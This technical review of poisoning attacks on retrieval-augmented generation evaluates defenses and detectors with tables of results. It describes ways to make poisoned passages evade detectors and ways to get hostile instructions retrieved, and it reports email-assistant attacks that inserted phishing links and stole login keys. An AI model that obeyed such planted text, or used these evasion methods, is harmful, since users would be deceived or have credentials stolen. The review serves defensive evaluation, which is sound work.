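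The team used 100 questions from HotpotQA, one poisoned passage per question, and Llama-3-8B as the answering model. The defense was an adapted version of TrustRAG. The table gives the number of answers that contained the attacker's text.

| Retrieval | Without TrustRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 of the 60 attacks that succeeded without it but introduced 20 new ones, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would credit TrustRAG with stopping a third of them and leave out the ones it introduced. Comparing only the totals would show no effect, even though 40 answers changed.

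H was +12 points on clean questions. TrustRAG's long answers may explain part of this, because a long answer is more likely to contain the attacker's text by chance. Their median length was about 170 words on a separate set of ordinary questions.

A rise in positive answers on clean questions can also make a defense look better than it is. Poisoning added 43 positive answers without TrustRAG (60 − 17) but only 31 with it (60 − 29). The difference of 12 comes entirely from the worse results on clean questions, since the total under attack was 60 in both cases. Dahal and Xiong therefore report N and H separately, along with the number of positive answers that remain under attack.

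### What the twenty introduced attacks really were

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers whose label had changed and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, string matching counted the attack as successful because the defended answer mentioned the attacker's claim, even though the answer questioned or rejected it, which is a sign of a working defense.

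The model judge then scored all the saved answers for endorsement. The next table compares its results with those from string matching for three defenses, again with one poisoned passage per question. KeywordAgg is adapted from the keyword version of RobustRAG, and the cautionary prompt instructs the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Defense | HotpotQA, contains the claim | HotpotQA, endorses it | NQ, contains the claim | NQ, endorses it |
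|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Cautionary prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

TrustRAG seems useless on HotpotQA and slightly worse than KeywordAgg on NQ when attack success is measured by string matching, but it is clearly the best of the three on both datasets when success is measured by judged endorsement. The judge was uncertain about 10 of TrustRAG's HotpotQA answers, but even if all 10 were endorsements, the total would be 21, well below the 35 without a defense.

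String matching hid harm as well as benefit. On HotpotQA, the cautionary prompt increased the number of answers counted as successful attacks by 12 under string matching and by 26 under judged endorsement. The prompt probably turned many answers that only mentioned the claim into answers that endorsed it.

The results also depend on whether the test saves the whole answer. An early version of the team's code kept only the first line of KeywordAgg's replies. As a result, string matching found the attacker's text in 23 of the 100 HotpotQA answers instead of 60, which made an ineffective defense look excellent. The team caught the error because it had also saved the full output, and it could then rescore the answers without rerunning the model.

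### How much weight these results can bear

Each cell in the table covers only 100 questions, and the questions share poisoned passages in groups of ten, so they are not fully independent. The 95% interval for TrustRAG's net reduction on HotpotQA runs from −12 to +13 points. In two variants that changed how the retriever encoded and compared passages, TrustRAG prevented 21 attacks each time and introduced 10 in one variant and 12 in the other. The tie at 20 was therefore partly luck, but TrustRAG introduced some attacks every time.

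All three defenses were adapted to a common test setup, so the scores do not rank the original systems. The answering model is also small, with 8 billion parameters. The team checked the attack on a 70-billion-parameter model but did not repeat the full defense tests on it. A larger model might respond differently to a warning or to conflicting evidence.

The largest gap in the results is whether TrustRAG still answers ordinary questions well. The team gave it 200 other HotpotQA questions with clean retrieval. The judge marked 29 answers correct and 24 wrong but could not decide on the other 147, so the number of correct answers could be anywhere from 29 to 176. The judge also matched human labels less often on correctness than on endorsement. TrustRAG made the model much less likely to endorse the attacker's claim, but the test can't show whether users would still get useful answers.

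### How refusals can make a defense look good

If a defense makes the system refuse every question, the attack success rate (ASR) for targeted poisoning is zero. A defense that causes fewer refusals can also lower ASR this way, which can easily go unnoticed. According to a November 2026 thesis by He, none of the papers reviewed report the share of questions that a defended system refuses. Some report accuracy, which reveals refusals only indirectly.

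Some studies outside that review do report refusals. Lee and Kim list abstention as one of their four outcomes, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) separates abstentions, wrong answers traceable to planted text, and other wrong answers. In that study, GPT-5-mini mostly abstained under attack, which kept its rate of traceable poisoning extremely low. A model that often abstains can therefore have a low ASR with no added defense while leaving many questions unanswered.

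One experiment measured the effect of refusals in LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves from text chunks and from a graph of facts extracted from them by a language model. The experiment poisoned 72 questions about building regulations, left 78 unpoisoned, and ran each three times. One layer of the defense lowered the ranking of any document not on an official list. Another compared each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cited, and withheld the answer if it could not confirm every sentence. A third layer, which checked the graph, had no measurable effect.

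| Defense | ASR | Refused | Correct, of all poisoned questions | Correct, of those answered | Correct on unpoisoned questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 42% | 90% |
| Document filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 86% | 92% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 17% | 15% |
| Filter and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 84% | 32% |

Before the tests, He required the full defense to keep the attack success rate at or below both 10% and half the undefended rate. Six of the seven combinations of layers met this standard, four of them by refusing most of the poisoned questions. The answer check met it when used alone, even though the system then correctly answered only 5% of the poisoned questions and 15% of the unpoisoned ones.

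The combination of filter and answer check has the lowest ASR in the table, but it answered only 23% of the poisoned questions. It got 84% of those right, which is about 19% of all the poisoned questions. Accuracy over all questions, with refusals counted as wrong, is a fairer way to compare systems that refuse at different rates.

An ASR of zero also doesn't prove that a defense recognized false text. In He's main test, the answer check never found that the evidence contradicted an answer. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm a sentence. This was partly due to the setup, since LightRAG cites whole files and the check therefore compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A better-designed check might refuse far less often, and these figures come from one system with one answering model.

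Refusing can still be worthwhile if wrong answers are costly. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 unit and a refusal costs r. On the poisoned questions, the undefended system gave answers that were wrong or incomplete 58% of the time. With the answer check, the system did so 23% of the time and refused 72% of the time, so the check reduces the total cost if

0.23 + 0.72r < 0.58

This holds when a refusal is less than about half as bad as a wrong answer, which may well be true for building safety. But the calculation covers only poisoned questions, and the check also made the system refuse most unpoisoned ones. The document filter does better at any value of r, because only 14% of its answers were wrong or incomplete and it refused nothing.

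### Equal success rates, unequal harm

Wrong answers also differ in how much damage they do. A customer whom the help desk wrongly promises 90 days may miss the real deadline and lose the refund, while most customers wrongly told 14 days will return the goods sooner than they had to. In He's tests with fake amendments, one false value widened a stair, which wastes space, and another lowered the barrier at the edge of a roof from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm, which weakens protection against falls.

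He cites a study that measures such differences directly. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, a different team from the one behind PoisonedRAG, tested attacks on the memory that AI agents keep between tasks. Their experiments do not involve a shared corpus, but the measure could be applied to one. Each task has a list of requirements, and the loss is the share that the agent fails to meet. The severity of an attack is then

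severity = average of (loss with altered memory − loss with clean memory)

A severity of 0.10 means the share of requirements the agent fails rises by 10 percentage points. Researchers compared two ways of choosing among the same possible changes to an agent's memory. Picking the changes most likely to succeed raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 17.8 points over a random choice but raised severity by only 0.013. Picking the most harmful changes raised severity by 0.100 and still kept ASR high.

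An attack can have a positive ASR and a negative severity. DrunkAgent, an earlier attack, had an ASR of 10.6% on a set of tool-use tasks with GPT-4o, but the average loss fell by 0.136. The ASR in this study counts tasks that went from success to failure and ignores those that improved.

He tried a simpler approach for building regulations, giving each question a weight w of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. With e = 1 for a wrong or incomplete answer and 0 for a correct one,

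weighted error rate = (sum of w × e) / (sum of w)

Weighting the questions raised the error rate by half a percentage point on average, which is within the margin of error. It could not have changed the rate much, because 93 of the 150 questions had the highest weight. False values that loosened a requirement also succeeded exactly as often as those that tightened one. In this test, the unweighted rates did not hide a concentration of errors on the most dangerous questions.

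A real attacker can choose which question to target, so an average over a whole benchmark doesn't describe the harm from one well-chosen lie. A help-desk operator could list the questions where a false answer would do the most harm, such as those about refund deadlines or bank details, and report the results for those questions separately. More than one person should draw up the list, because opinions about severity differ. When He had the 150 safety weights assigned a second time, with the originals hidden, only 91 matched.

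## Detectors, telltale features of test poison, and false alarms

Researchers can test a detector without generating answers, by counting how many poisoned passages it misses and how many clean ones it flags. This avoids having to judge long answers, but the counts depend on how the researchers made the poison. If every poisoned passage in a test has a feature that clean passages lack, a detector can score almost perfectly by finding that feature, even if a real attacker's text wouldn't have it.

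Suppose a developer tests a detector for the help desk with poisoned passages that all begin "How long do I have to get my money back?" and then state a false refund period. A program that searches each passage for the customer's question would catch every one, but it would miss the review that simply claims the company has extended its refund period to 90 days. It might also flag the returns FAQ, which may well use the question as a heading.

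### Containment and length overlap

Kumar and Sahaym propose two measures of how easy test poison is to recognize:

containment = (poisoned passages that contain their target question word for word) / (all poisoned passages)

length overlap = (poisoned passages with a word count between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean corpus) / (all poisoned passages)

The first measure ignores capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. Both measures require only the poisoned passages, their target questions and the clean corpus, so a developer can compute them before running any detector. High containment or low length overlap means a detector could do well without examining a passage's claims.

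To test how useful these features are for detection, Kumar and Sahaym built two deliberately crude detectors. One checks whether the passage contains the target question, and the other checks only the passage's length. The table gives their miss rates on PoisonedRAG passages from four corpora, with false-positive rates in parentheses.

| Corpus | Containment | Length overlap | Question check | Length check |
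|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% (2.5%) | 100% (0%) |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% (0.5%) | 0% (0%) |
| Financial reports | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1% (30%) | 100% (0%) |
| Legal contracts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8% (3%) | 99% (0%) |

Containment is 1.00 throughout because PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of each poisoned passage. On the medical corpus, the poisoned passages are also much shorter than the clean ones, and a program that only counts words separates the two perfectly. A perfect score on that corpus is therefore not evidence that a sophisticated detector does more than count words.

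*CamoDocs* reports a similar result for complete systems. A filter that removes any passage closely matching the user's question kept the attack success rate (ASR) of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and prompt injection below 12% on three datasets with three open models. Without an attack, the filter had little effect on accuracy, because clean passages in these datasets rarely repeat a whole question. A help desk's FAQ pages may closely match users' questions, so the filter could remove clean passages there.

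The same filter barely affected the study's own attack, which does not copy the question and still succeeded 75% to 78% of the time on HotpotQA. Checking for copied questions is therefore an easy way to stop attackers who reuse published code, but it provides little evidence of how well a system resists other attackers.

### What 21 evaluations used

In their survey of 21 defense evaluations, Kumar and Sahaym also recorded what poison each one used, drawing on the papers and, where possible, the released code and data.

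| Poison used in the evaluation | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question word for word | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| Contains neither the question nor such a cue | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from what the researchers published | 6 |

Four of the five evaluations in the second row repeated the poisoned text two to ten times. In the fifth, every clean passage had exactly 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999.

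The six undetermined cases matter because a small choice can change the test. PoisonedRAG's public archive contains only the misleading half of each passage, and the attack code adds the question when it runs. A team that runs the code gets a containment of 1 and a team that loads the archive directly gets 0, yet both could truthfully report that they tested their defense on PoisonedRAG.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defense would use in deployment. Readers of those papers can't tell whether a low miss rate came from good detection or from removing a large share of all passages. Only one evaluation reported a ranking measure such as AUROC.

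Some real attackers will copy the question into a poisoned passage because this helps the passage get retrieved, so a test that does the same can still be realistic. Its results are misleading only if a developer assumes that they also apply to attackers who don't copy the question.

### Deleting the copied question

As noted earlier, the rebuilt RAGuard filter missed far more of PoisonedRAG's NQ passages after Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from them. The table adds AUROC and results for three other detectors from the same experiment. The deletion weakened the attack only slightly, since the retriever still returned 93% of the passages, down from 99%.

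| Detector | AUROC with the question | AUROC without it | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard filter (rebuilt) | 0.953 | 0.758 | 19% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.773 | 0.729 | 100% | 100% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's learned detector | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.5% | 12% |
| Question check | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0% | 88% |

RAGuard's false-positive rate stayed at about 6%, so it missed more poisoned passages without raising fewer false alarms. Cheng and colleagues, who concentrated on white-box attackers, originally found that RAGuard missed only 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages on NQ. The rebuilt version or its setup may therefore be weaker than the original, but both miss rates in the table come from the same rebuilt filter.

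The learned detector seems to have kept working after the change, but Kumar and Sahaym attribute this largely to another cue, passage length. PoisonedRAG's NQ passages have a median of about 28 words without the question, compared with 81 for clean passages. Length overlap is 1.00 on NQ only because clean passages vary so much in length that even very short ones are within the normal range. When the team used poison made by editing a real passage and also matched its length, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.518, barely better than chance, and it missed 95% of the poisoned passages. The retriever still returned 86% of them. A good score on both measures therefore does not prove that a test set is free of shortcuts.

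Two filters that compare the retrieved passages with one another lost much less effectiveness. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of TrustRAG's clustering stage and of RAGDefender, which also looks for groups of similar passages. Each filter received five clean and five poisoned passages per question. Deleting the copied question reduced the share of poison removed from 99.6% to 98.0% for TrustRAG and from 88% to 83% for RAGDefender. Even without the copied question, five passages that support the same false answer still resemble one another.

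The resemblance among the poisoned passages comes from PoisonedRAG's design and remains after the question is deleted, so this result doesn't show that the filters are better at analyzing what the passages mean. Their performance also dropped further when they received only the retriever's five highest-ranked passages, with TrustRAG removing 85% of the poison instead of 99% and RAGDefender removing 60% instead of 71%.

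In that second test, deleting the copied question also cut the average number of poisoned passages in the top five from 4.8 to 2.4. As a result, RAGDefender let through fewer poisoned passages per question after the deletion (0.97) than before (1.37), even though it caught a smaller share. A developer who looks only at the miss rate would conclude that the system had become less safe, so the number of poisoned passages that reach the model belongs in the report too.

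With the copied question, TrustRAG also returned no passages for 84 of the 100 questions. The top five passages were usually all poisoned, so removing everything counted as excellent detection. The test rarely measured whether the filter could keep a good passage while discarding a bad one.

### Ranking is different from deciding

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks passages. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. A deployed detector, however, has to decide whether each passage's score is above or below a threshold.

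Suppose the help desk's detector scores passages from 0 to 1 and removes anything above 0.5. In testing, clean passages score between 0.01 and 0.06 and poisoned ones between 0.95 and 0.99. The ranking is perfect, so AUROC is 1, and the detector removes every poisoned passage. Then an attacker writes differently, and the new poisoned passages score between 0.20 and 0.30. They all still score higher than every clean passage, so AUROC is still 1. But none scores above 0.5, so the detector removes none of them.

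Kumar and Sahaym produced a less extreme version of this with medical poison. They kept the copied question and the false claim in each poisoned passage, but padded it to the length of a typical clean one with shuffled words from the clean corpus. Their learned detector had caught all of the original poisoned passages. At its usual threshold, it missed 98.6% of the padded ones, although its AUROC was still 0.953. The share of planted passages that reached the model's context rose from 0% to 94%.

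At a threshold that flags 5% of clean passages, the same detector would have missed 32%. That is still a serious miss rate, but it is far below the 98.6% at the original threshold, which therefore caused many of the misses. Developers can set a threshold like this without any poisoned examples by scoring a large sample of clean passages and choosing the value that 5% of them exceed. This would raise more false alarms, since the original threshold flagged almost no clean passages.

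The detector had apparently learned that short passages are dangerous, so it treated longer ones as safe. When Kumar and Sahaym trained a version without length as an input, it missed 2.6% of the padded passages. A different type of model with the same inputs as the original, including length, missed none. The near-total failure was therefore a fault in one detector, and others may not share it. But the experiment proves that a filter with a high AUROC can still let nearly everything through.

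Changing the threshold can't help if the detector also fails to rank poisoned passages above clean ones. With a threshold that gives 5% false positives, the RAGuard filter would still miss 80% of poisoned NQ passages that lack the copied question. On the medical corpus, removing both the copied question and the length cue reduced the learned detector's ranking to chance, so no threshold worked. Removing them also weakened the attack, because the retriever returned only 18% of the altered passages.

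The choice of padding also affects the conclusion. With ordinary clean sentences as padding, the rebuilt RAGuard missed 52% of the medical poison and a perplexity filter missed 36%. With shuffled words, both caught all of it. These filters measure how natural a text looks on average, so fluent sentences hide the poison, while shuffled words make the whole text look unnatural. Kumar and Sahaym first attributed the perplexity result to length, but withdrew that claim after the second test.

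When test poison is too easy to detect, it can't help a developer choose a threshold. Kumar and Sahaym compared a fixed threshold of 0.5 with two thresholds based on how harmful each kind of error is. In 12 of 26 test conditions, all three gave the same result for every passage. The scores were so close to 0 or 1 that any threshold in between would have worked equally well. A threshold chosen on such a test is close to arbitrary, and its weakness shows only against less obvious attacks.

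All of this evidence comes from small experiments. The study used four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 evaluation questions each, one small retriever and no reranker. In 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack, the team regenerated the poison from published templates, which may have made it more uniform than real attackers' text. The NQ test with PoisonedRAG's own passages is the exception, which makes it the strongest result. The team also rebuilt most of the defenses, and an early version of one blocked most clean passages until the team corrected an error.

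Containment and length overlap also predict less about individual detectors than about whole test sets. They predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defense. A developer can use them as a reason to distrust a nearly perfect score, but not to predict which detector will fail.

### Detectors that fail when there is more poison

The number of poisoned passages can matter as much as their wording. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that use only the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. One measures a gap between the scores, and another their spread. If the pattern is unusual, the system abstains. They set each threshold on 500 clean questions so that about 1% of clean contexts would trigger an alarm.

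The table shows how many successful attacks each detector stopped, out of all attacks that succeeded without it. Llama-3-8B wrote the answers.

| Dataset and detector | One poisoned passage per question | Five per question |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, score gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| HotpotQA, score spread | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| NQ, score gap | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| NQ, score spread | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

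Suppose, for example, that one planted passage scores 0.90 and the four clean passages retrieved with it score about 0.60. The planted passage stands out. If the attacker plants five such passages, all five retrieved passages score about 0.90, and none stands out. On HotpotQA with five planted passages per question, every context contained only poison, so the detector had no clean passage to compare with the poison.

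For both detectors, AUROC on HotpotQA fell from 0.999 to 0.46, so this time the ranking failed as well as the threshold. Even when allowed 20% false positives instead of 1%, no detector in the study stopped more than 4 of the 96 attacks. The score-gap detector failed in the same way with Mistral-7B, stopping 78 of 80 successful attacks that used one passage but none of the 100 that used five. It also failed when the team encoded all passages at the same maximum length or switched to cosine similarity.

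A third detector, which uses the lowest score in the context, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five poisoned passages. The reverse rule, flagging unusually high minimum scores, would have separated these poisoned contexts from the clean ones completely. Dahal and Xiong chose not to reverse the rule after seeing the attack, because the result would then have measured how well they could fit a detector to a known attack.

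Newer detectors can depend, less obviously, on the same assumption that most retrieved passages are clean. *RAGSentinel* (2026) presents a filter that adds each retrieved passage to the question and measures how a model's internal representation shifts. Clean passages tend to shift it in a common direction, and the filter removes those that don't fit. The paper makes the assumption explicit. An attacker who supplies most of the context could make the clean passages look like the outliers.

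Filters that look for groups of similar passages, such as TrustRAG's clustering, have the opposite weakness and do little against a single planted passage. The RAGuard filter avoids both problems in principle, because it compares each passage with a random sample of the corpus instead of with the other retrieved passages. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, its miss rate and false-positive rate stayed about the same as the number of planted passages grew. Accuracy began to fall above seven planted passages per question, when too few relevant clean texts were left. But as the deletion test showed, a filter that judges passages one at a time may rely on cues that an attacker can remove.

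A developer therefore needs to test any detector with several amounts of poison, from a single passage to enough to fill the context. Averaging the results could hide the problem. On HotpotQA, the score-gap detector stopped 59 of 156 successful attacks overall (38%), a rate that matches neither of the two situations.

### Why most alarms can be false

Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. Cheng and colleagues found that RAGuard flagged 4.3% of clean passages on NQ, 2.5% on MS MARCO and 6.3% on HotpotQA. They measured much higher rates for TrustRAG, at 21%, 47% and 33%, though RAGuard is their own method.

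The harm from these removals depends on how much the model needs the documents. *CamoDocs* compares TrustRAG's effect on HotpotQA and NeoQA when there is no attack and Llama-3.1-8B answers the questions. NeoQA's questions are about fictional events that a model can't have learned about in training.

| Dataset | Retrieved passages removed | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with ordinary retrieval | Accuracy with TrustRAG |
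|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 13% | 37% | 49% | 44% |
| NeoQA | 91% | 3% | 29% | 6% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed almost all the benefit of retrieval. Accuracy never rose above 13% at any clustering threshold tested. The help desk is more like NeoQA than HotpotQA.

Even a much lower false-positive rate can be a problem when poisoned passages are rare. Suppose the help desk answers 200,000 questions a year with five passages each, so it retrieves 1,000,000 passages, of which 100 are poisoned. Its detector has a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Then

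true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995

Only 90 of about 50,000 alarms are real, or roughly 1 in 560. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take a member of staff more than 800 hours.

In general, if π is the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

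The same detector would look very good in a typical test. Cheng and colleagues retrieve 15 passages per question and plant five, so up to a third of the passages are poisoned. With π = 1/3, the formula gives 90% real alarms, compared with about one in 560 at the help desk. For half of the help desk's alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

Published precision figures, which give the share of alarms that are real, therefore rarely hold in a deployed system. The study of the other *RAGuard*, the method that trains the retriever, also tests a text classifier. The classifier had a precision of 85% on poison made by rewriting real NQ passages, but it caught only 23% of the poisoned texts. The test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned texts, so these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 4%. At the help desk, the classifier would raise about 23 true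 alarms and 40,000 false ones.

Better detectors reduce the problem but don't remove it. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes a detector that examines the language model's internal activations and classifies whole answers instead of passages. It caught about 98% of poisoned answers, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. If the help desk's 100 poisoned passages affected 20 answers, the detector would catch nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 2,000 correct answers. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which developers who use a commercial API usually don't have.

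Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system silently removes each flagged passage, Kumar and Sahaym's cost rule applies. Let p be the probability that a passage is poisoned, and ρ the cost of letting a poisoned passage through divided by the cost of removing a clean one. Removing the passage has the lower expected cost if

pρ > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + ρ)

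For an average flagged passage at the help desk, p is about 0.0018, so removal is worthwhile only if letting a poisoned passage through does at least 555 times as much harm as removing a clean one. That could be true for a false bank account number, but probably not for most questions about product features. Removing many of the clean passages does little harm because they don't contain the answer. Removing the refund policy would do more, and a detector that flags its wording might remove it every time a customer asks about refunds.

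The help desk can raise the share of alarms that are real, using the same detector, by checking only text that outsiders can write. If customer reviews make up 10,000 of the million retrieved passages and include all 100 poisoned ones, the detector still raises 90 true alarms, but false alarms fall from 49,995 to 495. About 15% of alarms are then real. The filter also can't flag the refund policy by mistake, although it would miss poison from a compromised employee account.

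## Experiments on the whole retrieval pipeline

Many poisoning tests leave out steps that a real system performs. They index each planted passage whole and send the retriever's best matches straight to the language model. A company's system usually splits documents into chunks before indexing them, may rerank the results, and may hold many documents that compete with the planted one. Attacks that succeed in a simplified test can fail under any of these conditions unless the attacker has prepared for them.

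In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) ran an early test of a complete system, using a popular toolkit's default settings, with chunks of 1,000 characters, six retrieved chunks and no reranker. Without poison, the system correctly answered 89 of 119 questions about Wikipedia pages. After they planted one plainly written false document per question, it gave only the false answer to 23 questions and both the false and correct answers to another 22. When they altered the documents to rank higher, most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, or 60% if answers with both claims count as successes.

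### Getting hostile instructions retrieved

Chang and colleagues studied retrieval separately, using eleven standard search collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They chose 100 questions from each collection, planted one text per question, and checked whether it appeared among the five best matches. The text contained an instruction for the model to answer "Yes" to any question. When it contained only this instruction, ordinary questions never retrieved it.

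The team then added a short string of tokens to the start of the order. They used an automated search to find a string that brings the whole text closer to the target question. The search needs access to the embedding model's public interface but not to its parameters or the corpus. The table shows how often the text reached the top five with strings of different lengths.

| Collection | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
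|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 8% | 35% | 74% |
| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 2% | 17% | 78% |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 0% | 8% | 88% |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 7% | 49% | 99% |
| HotpotQA | 11% | 80% | 100% |
| NFCorpus (medical information) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all eleven | 28% | 63% | 94% |

Making one string cost $0.21 with embedding models from OpenAI and Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with any of the models. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the attack reached the top five results every time with seven of the eight embedding models tested and 90% of the time with OpenAI's. A newer or larger embedding model therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who could query it.

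Retrieval did not guarantee that the attack succeeded. On NQ, the ten-token version was almost always retrieved, but a dozen small open models followed the instruction to answer "Yes" on 20% to 100% of questions, depending on the model.

Two simple defenses at the retrieval stage gave little protection. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered retrieval of the planted texts by less than 10% on most collections, and it had no effect when the attacker had prepared for several wordings. A perplexity filter could detect the original planted texts, but not those from an attacker who had adapted to it.

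### Corpus competition

The size of the collection had no visible effect on these results. Chang and colleagues found a better explanation in what they call corpus competition, which measures how closely the clean documents match the question. If a system retrieves k chunks, then

competition = similarity between the question and the k-th best clean chunk

A single planted text gets into the top k only if its own similarity to the question is higher than this value.

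In the earlier help-desk example, k was 3 and the three best clean chunks scored 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. The competition was 0.58, so the false review was retrieved with a score of 0.69. If the company had two more pages about the refund period that each scored 0.70, the third-best clean chunk would score 0.70 and the review would not be retrieved. Other documents in the corpus make no difference unless they match the question well.

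On NFCorpus, competition averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The MS MARCO comparison is stronger evidence because both groups used the same corpus and embedding model. Competition also explains much of the effect of adding correct texts to the corpora in RAG Security Bench.

Retrieving more chunks makes it easier for a poisoned chunk to be included, because it has to outrank only the tenth-best clean chunk, for example, instead of the third-best. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of a RAG system and found that raising k, the number of chunks retrieved, from 2 to 5 increased the share of questions for which the system retrieved poisoned text by about 9 percentage points. The extra chunks may also give the model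 more correct evidence, so a developer has to check the answers as well.

Developers can measure competition without running an attack by recording the score of the lowest-ranked chunk retrieved for each common question. Questions with unusually low scores are the easiest to attack. The scores are comparable only within one embedding model, and a high score doesn't prove that the clean chunks contain the right answer. For example, five pages that mention refunds without giving the deadline could keep a false review out of the results but leave the customer's question unanswered.

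### When copying the question is enough

PoisonedRAG copied the target question into its poisoned passages, which filled 96% of the context on NQ. But Chang and colleagues describe the same technique as mostly ineffective. On ArguAna, it got the planted instruction into the top five results only about 20% of the time.

Most of this apparent contradiction comes from what the planted text is about. A passage that claims the refund period is 90 days matches a question about refunds fairly well, while an order to answer "Yes" to everything matches it less well because it isn't about refunds. In the appendix to the full version of their paper, Chang and colleagues repeated PoisonedRAG's setup with one false passage per question. The table compares those results with the results of their main experiment.

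| Planted text | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile order alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False answer alone | 56% | 46% | 100% |
| False answer with the question copied in | 99% | 97% | 100% |

The false answers already had a large advantage in retrieval, so copying the question only had to make up what they still lacked. On HotpotQA, they didn't need the copied question. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the order was tested with the embedding model GTE and the false answers with Contriever.

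The retriever may matter too. In RAG Security Bench, which uses Contriever, hostile instructions that included the target question took up 91% of the context on NQ. Some setups can therefore easily retrieve an off-topic instruction if it contains the question. RAG Security Bench also planted several texts per question and worded its instructions differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to Contriever.

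The length limit on the copied text probably explains the very low figure on ArguAna. Chang and colleagues compared their optimized strings with copied questions of the same length, up to 20 tokens. That is enough for a typical NQ question, which averages nine words. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments that average 193 words, so the copy would have contained only about a tenth of the query.

Copying also looks more effective in their own tests with an email assistant than their summary suggests. In four of five tasks, a hostile email with the user's question copied in was retrieved every time. In the fifth, the email was designed to spread itself through the assistant's replies, and it was retrieved 56% of the time with GPT-4o. Its average similarity to the search query was 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 in the other tasks. The assistant also rewrites the user's question before it searches,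 so a copy of the original wording matches the query less closely.

For the help desk, the difference between false facts and hostile orders matters more than the exact effect of copying, because false facts are much easier to get retrieved. About half or more of the plain false passages in these tests reached the top five without help. The system may therefore retrieve a false refund period that an outsider simply posts, but the outsider would have to do something more to get it to retrieve a hostile instruction in a review.

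### Checking whether the stages multiply

The email tests also allow a check of the formula from the beginning, which multiplies the probabilities of entry, retrieval and adoption. Chang and colleagues measured how often the assistant carried out a planted order when the text was always in its context. They also measured the retrieval rate and the final success rate when the email contained a copy of the question. Every email was already in the mailbox, so the probability of entry was 1 and the final rate should equal the product of the other two probabilities.

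| Attacker's goal | Model | Success with the text always in context | Retrieval | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link in a reply | GPT-4o | 77% | 56% | 43% | 38% |
| Phishing link in a reply | GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| Theft of login keys, several agents | GPT-4o | 58% | 100% | 58% | 56% |
| Mass email to all contacts | GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 100% | 47% | 64% |

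The prediction is close in the first three rows and too low in the last. It is also too low for the attack whose email contained both an optimized string and a copy of the question. Retrieval was again 100%, so the formula predicts 58%, but the attack stole login keys in 80% of trials. Copying the question may raise adoption as well as retrieval, because it can make an instruction look more relevant to the task. Chance may also explain part of these differences, since the samples are small, with ten questions and five runs each.

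A developer who measures adoption with a bare instruction and retrieval with a different, optimized version could therefore underestimate the combined risk.

### Transfer between embedding models

An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a system uses can optimize the text for one model and hope it works on another. Chang and colleagues tested every pairing of their eight models on FiQA.

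| Embedding model in the attacked system | Retrieval of text made for that model | Retrieval of text made for another model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 100% | 90–100% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 100% | 70–90% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 100% | 70–100% |
| Alibaba text-embedding-v4 | 100% | 60–100% |
| GTE | 100% | 40–60% |
| Voyage 3.5 Lite | 100% | 30–60% |
| Contriever | 100% | 20–40% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 90% | 0–30% |

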